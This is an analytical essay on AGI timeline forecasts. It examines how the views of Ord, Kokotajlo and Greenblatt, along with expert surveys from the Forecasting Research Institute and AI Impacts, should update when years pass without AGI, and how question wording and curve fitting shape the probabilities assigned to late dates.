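Ord thinks that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether AGI is near or far. His first reason is that well-informed people from many fields have disagreed about the date for years. To hold a narrow forecast, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of them understands the matter better than you do, although equally capable people must be right about half the time when they disagree with you. His second reason is that many of these experts have broad forecasts themselves. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI very soon, has an 80% interval that runs from 2027 to after 2050. In a set of leading forecasts from 2023 that Epoch AI collected, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

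This is a convincing argument against a forecast as narrow as Amodei's, but it is less useful for deciding what to believe after a missed date, because averaging several forecasts gives a broader one without showing that any of them is right about the late years. If Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts are given equal weight, ignoring the difference in their milestones, the average chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 35%. Kokotajlo's forecast leaves about a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2040, and Ord's leaves nearly 50%. If 2040 passes without AGI, Ord's forecast therefore gets about 70% of the weight in the average. The chance of AGI in the 2040s is then 21–29%, which is closer to Ord's figure than to Kokotajlo's. After a long enough wait, the average is close to the forecast of whoever left the most probability for late dates, and that person may have done so for poor reasons.

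The forecasters also influence one another. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates. Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on how quickly AI's help with programming is growing. Ord's two reasons can therefore overlap. If forecasters broaden their forecasts because other experts disagree with them, using both reasons counts some of that disagreement twice. Greenblatt tries to prevent this by giving figures close to what he would believe if he ignored other people's opinions. When he takes those opinions into account, his forecast becomes a little broader and its median later.

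A simple average also ignores evidence that could resolve some of the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AGI is. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded. If AI has mastered almost every benchmark by 2030 without reaching AGI, that will support Mechanize's view, and its forecast should get more weight. If progress on benchmarks has stalled, the missed date will be much weaker evidence for that view.

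### Whether to plan for a late arrival

Ord wants people working on AI safety to take late dates more seriously. Many valuable projects, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or writing a book, need at least five years to produce results. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He has since met many people who say it inspired them to work on those risks. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have a real effect. His forecast gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value, compared with only about half on Kokotajlo's forecast.

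He also expects a late AGI to arrive in a very different world. By 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a much stronger Chinese chip industry and high unemployment caused by AI. People who warned about AI might have lost their influence after so many years without the changes they predicted. He therefore advises against relying too heavily on plans that suit only today's politicians and companies.

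Greenblatt replied in a comment that most people should still concentrate on an early arrival. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks that work aimed at an early arrival does more good if AGI comes early than work aimed at a late arrival does if AGI comes late. His reasons are that fewer people are working on the problem now, that the world will have changed less before an early arrival, so it is easier to know what will help, and that an early arrival is more dangerous, so people have more chance to make a difference.

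Ord and Greenblatt differ partly because they assign different probabilities to AI arriving within five years. With Ord's 20%, work that helps only if AI arrives by then has to do more than four times as much good in that case as slower work does if AI arrives later. With Greenblatt's 50%, it only has to do slightly more. Some of the gap between their probabilities comes from their using different milestones, because AI could automate its own development well before it transforms the world.

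The leverage itself is also disputed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts that neglect and danger are important reasons to focus on an early arrival but argues that other major considerations, including how valuable the future would be, favor the other side. Greenblatt has some sympathy for this. He says the best counterargument to his view is that a large share of the work should go into making a good future better, and that such work may have more leverage if AGI arrives late, though he doesn't currently agree with either claim. Ord accepts that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after allowing for all this.

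Greenblatt adds that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early. How much remains useful after a delay probably depends on the reason for it. Safety methods designed for systems much like today's should still apply after a treaty that held such systems back, but some may be useless if AGI needs a new paradigm.

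Waiting to see whether 2030 passes without AGI doesn't make the choice much easier. If it does pass without AGI, a five-year project started then has a 25–29% chance of finishing too late on Ord's forecast, compared with 20% for one started now. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance is about 46%, only slightly lower than for a project started now.

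## What surveys and forecasting platforms imply

Forecasters who publish their AGI dates read and influence one another. Surveys reach people outside that circle, including many who have hardly thought about when AGI will arrive. Respondents typically put far more probability on late years than Kokotajlo's forecast does, so a date passing without AGI changes their forecasts less. But their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and the way organisers turn a few numbers from each person into a full forecast can greatly affect the probability of late years.

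### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made up of over 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts seem to take the task seriously, since they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

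In April and May 2026 the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It also asked what year this will happen, if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be available to buy and cost no more than five times as much to run as a human worker. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

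The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because the experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, we have to multiply their probabilities by 80%. That gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The next table spreads each block of probability evenly over its years:

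| | Spring 2026 | After an empty 2030 | After an empty 2040 | After an empty 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2050 | 40% | 36% | 23% | – |
| AGI by the end of 2065 | 60% | 57% | 49% | 33% |
| AGI before 2100 | 80% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Median | 2058 | 2060 | 2067 | 2082 |

The panel's headline date of 2050 is the median if AGI is assumed to arrive this century. With the 20% for "later or never" included, the median is 2058.

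The column for 2030 is partly guesswork, because the experts' earliest published figure is for 2039. But whatever they believe about the years before 2039, their chance of AGI before 2100 should be between 75% and 80% if 2030 passes without it. The yearly chance of AGI averages 1.6% until 2039, rises to 2.7% in the 2050s and falls only to 2% after 2065. The experts therefore don't seem to think that AGI will come either this decade or not at all, although a short peak around 2030 wouldn't be visible in a single figure for the years before 2040.

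Multiplying these medians can mislead, because they may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 30%, 90% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 30%. If the first and third experts swapped their second answers, that median would be 50%. The product is exactly right if the experts who are most confident of AGI also expect it soonest. That tendency is plausible, so 40% is probably a fair approximation.

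The definition also affects which years count as having passed without AGI. People in 2026 were already arguing about whether AGI had arrived, so it could exist for years before half the panel agreed that it did. An AGI that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count. Some of the 20% for "later or never" may therefore reflect doubts about whether the panel would agree or a company would sell it, rather than doubts about the technology. A footnote in the same post describes the standard as beating top human performance, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

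The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the experts underestimated progress over the next eight months, they may also have put too much probability on AGI arriving in the second half of the century, but one result on software tasks is weak evidence about when a system will master every office job.

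### Answer options that may steer the answers

One of the panel's earlier questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that the panel will favor the moderate scenario, but expects 23% of its members to choose the rapid one, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario while thinking it has no chance. After a critic pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

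Critics also complained that even the slow scenario had AI doing much of the work of research assistants, software engineers and travel agents. Someone who expected much less had no suitable option, and the list may have made very fast progress seem more normal than it is. Defenders of the question replied that respondents only had to choose the best match. They added that the experts expected just 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, so it can't have struck many of them as absurdly fast.

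This second reply isn't convincing, because defenders could have cited either result as proof that the wording did no harm. If the experts had said 95%, defenders could have argued that the experts had seen through the framing. Giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers would show whether the wording matters.

### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is too old to be a current forecast, but its experiments with wording are still useful. For that round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

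Some of these researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The 50% dates, which Aguilera Briones cites, were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. They should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and gives more of each forecast:

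| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(He reads 2110 off the curve for occupations where Grace and colleagues report 2116.)

If 2047 ends without machines that can do every task, the chance that they arrive by 2110 is 60%. If 2051 ends without machines that can do every occupation, the chance that they arrive by 2110 is 38%.

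Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Disruption alone could explain the gap only if researchers saw about a 60% chance of a war or similar event delaying the machines past 2051, which would make them about as pessimistic as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read about tasks, or they may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

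The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases could easily make full automation seem further off. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

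Readers often see only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski found seven papers that quoted at least one of the two dates, and six of them quoted only the earlier one.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

In a second experiment, AI Impacts randomly split respondents in half and changed only the form of the answer. One half gave the number of years until machines had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task, and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. So the 50% date was 20 years away in the first group and 40 in the second.

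The two groups differ just as much in the probability they give to later dates. The first group puts roughly a fifth of its probability after 2063, and the second puts half there. If 2043 ends without such machines, the first group's answers imply a more than 50% chance that they arrive in the following 20 years, and the second group's imply a 29% chance.

Each form of the question may bias the answers. Asking for the year by which something is 90% likely suggests that there is such a year. Respondents who disagreed had to write something like "never", which the organisers entered as 100 million years. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that all three are sensible timeframes.

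AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that experts give inconsistent predictions when questions are worded differently, and that their answers should be treated as rough estimates. The survey's organisers test several wordings and report the differences. They average the answers to these two forms with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. That seems a reasonable compromise, but neither group gave the resulting forecast.

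The FAQ also addresses another study, in which people's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when researchers gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a fair defence of middling probabilities, but a weaker defence of the smallest ones, such as a 1% chance that AGI never arrives, because in that range a person may not distinguish between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

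A low response rate does not necessarily distort a forecast much. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than others did. Correcting for this would make the forecast only slightly earlier.

### How the fitted curve creates the tail

Each respondent gave only three points. The organisers fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a fairly thin tail, to those points to fill in the other years. For people who answered about 10, 20 and 40 years, the probabilities for years after 2063 come entirely from the curve.

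The next table shows how much this matters by fitting two distributions to the median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%, as if one person had given them all. One is a gamma distribution, and the other is a log-normal, another common lopsided curve with a thicker tail. Both match the 10% and 50% answers exactly and come fairly close to the 30% answer.

| | Respondent's answer | Gamma | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
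| By 2033 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| By 2043 | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| By 2063 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By 2100 | – | 79% | 73% |
| By 2223 | – | 99% | 93% |
| By 2100, after an empty 2040 | – | 74% | 65% |
| By 2100, after an empty 2063 | – | 59% | 46% |

The respondent's answers give us no reason to prefer either curve. But if machines still can't do every task in 2063, one curve implies that they probably will by 2100, and the other implies that they probably won't. The difference is smaller if we condition on 2040 instead, because the next 23 years are still within the range the respondent was thinking about.

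Fitting a curve to a respondent's answers can also remove almost all of the probability they left for later dates. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, which left 10% for later. The fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%, which left only 0.02%. He found extremely poor fits in more than 15% of the data. But when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each person's points, the combined forecast barely changed.

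That result is reassuring about the survey's published dates, but the shape of the far tail remains uncertain because his flexible curves also rely on assumptions beyond a respondent's last point.

### Averaging people who disagree

The combined forecast for occupations reaches 80% only in 2843, mostly because it averages very different answers. Adamczewski found that the probabilities individual respondents gave for 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so an average near 50% describes hardly any of them. In their forecasts for 2500, most respondents are almost certain that machines will be able to do every occupation, but enough others disagree to keep the average below 80% for centuries longer.

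He prefers to take the median respondent's probability for each year and combine the questions about tasks and occupations. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. If AGI has not arrived by 2048, the chance that it arrives by 2103 is 75%. Choosing the median over the average has a large effect, but he has very little confidence that the median is better.

The average has a clear advantage for working out what to believe after a missed date, because weight can then shift towards those who expected a long wait, as it does in the average of Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts. By Adamczewski's count, the middle half of experts gave probabilities for 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%. Someone who trusts an expert at each end equally should give the sceptic 71% of the weight if 2048 passes without AGI. A median can't be treated as a weighting of particular experts in this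 way, because a different person may be in the middle each year.

### Separating lost time from changed minds

The test that Orr applied to individual Metaculus users also works for groups. After an empty year in which nobody learns anything new about AI, a group's median should move later by roughly this many years:

Probability of the year that passed / (2 × probability of a year near the median)

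A year that passes without AGI removes some probability from before the median. The median then has to move later, past half that amount of probability, to split the remainder equally. If AGI was as likely to arrive in the year that passed as in a year near the median, the median moves six months. If the hazard is constant, AGI was twice as likely to arrive in the year that passed, so the median moves a full year and stays the same number of years away.

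The next table applies the same reasoning to the AI Impacts dates for machines that can do every task. It assumes that probability is spread evenly between the published dates and continues at the same rate just after the median.

| | 2016 survey | Required by 2022 | 2022 survey | Required by 2023 | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2025 | 2030 | 2029 | 2030 | 2027 |
| 50% chance by | 2061 | 2064 | 2060 | 2061 | 2047 |

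Between 2016 and 2022 the 10% date moved four years later. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2022, the 2016 answers implied a move of about five years, so the later date does not show growing pessimism. The median moved one year earlier when it should have moved three years later, which means researchers had become about four years more optimistic. In 2023, after 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median was 14 years earlier than the 2022 answers implied.

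Each survey reached different people, and the 2023 one covered six venues instead of two. This probably didn't cause the shift, because researchers from the original two venues answered very similarly to the others. If the 2023 respondents had learned nothing since except that AGI hadn't arrived, their median in late 2026 should be between 2049 and 2055.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those answers imply an 80% chance by 2075 if 2050 passes without it. The 2026 panel's headline date is also 2050, but its answers imply only a 43% chance by 2075 if 2050 passes without AGI. The two groups had different members and used different definitions, but they disagree much more about the tail than about the median.

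Metaculus suits this kind of test because users can revise their forecasts at any time. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the median for a question about AGI is 2033, with 8% of the probability on 2027 and 6% on 2033. If 2027 passes without AGI, that alone should push the median eight months further into the future. If the median moves by two years, the other 16 months reflect a change of mind.

A platform's users also change over time. Newcomers who expect AGI soon can move the median earlier without anyone revising a forecast, and people who never return may leave outdated forecasts behind. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by comparing the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave to one question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They predicted the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture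 at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small increases came even though 2040 was nine months closer, so they reflect a change of mind.

### Asking the question directly

None of these timing questions covers what people would believe if a given year passed without AGI. The institute's question about the year of AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The same survey included a question about which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. That question comes closer, but the answers don't give a probability of AGI in the years after 2040.

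Researchers could ask the panel directly for the chance of AGI by 2065 if 2040 ends without it. The panel's existing answers imply 49%. If the experts said 30% instead, they would have to change at least one of their earlier answers to be consistent. They could lower their chance of AGI by 2065 from 60% to 45%, or raise their chance of AGI by 2040 from 22% to 43%. The first change would imply later AGI and the second earlier AGI, and their existing answers don't show which they would choose.
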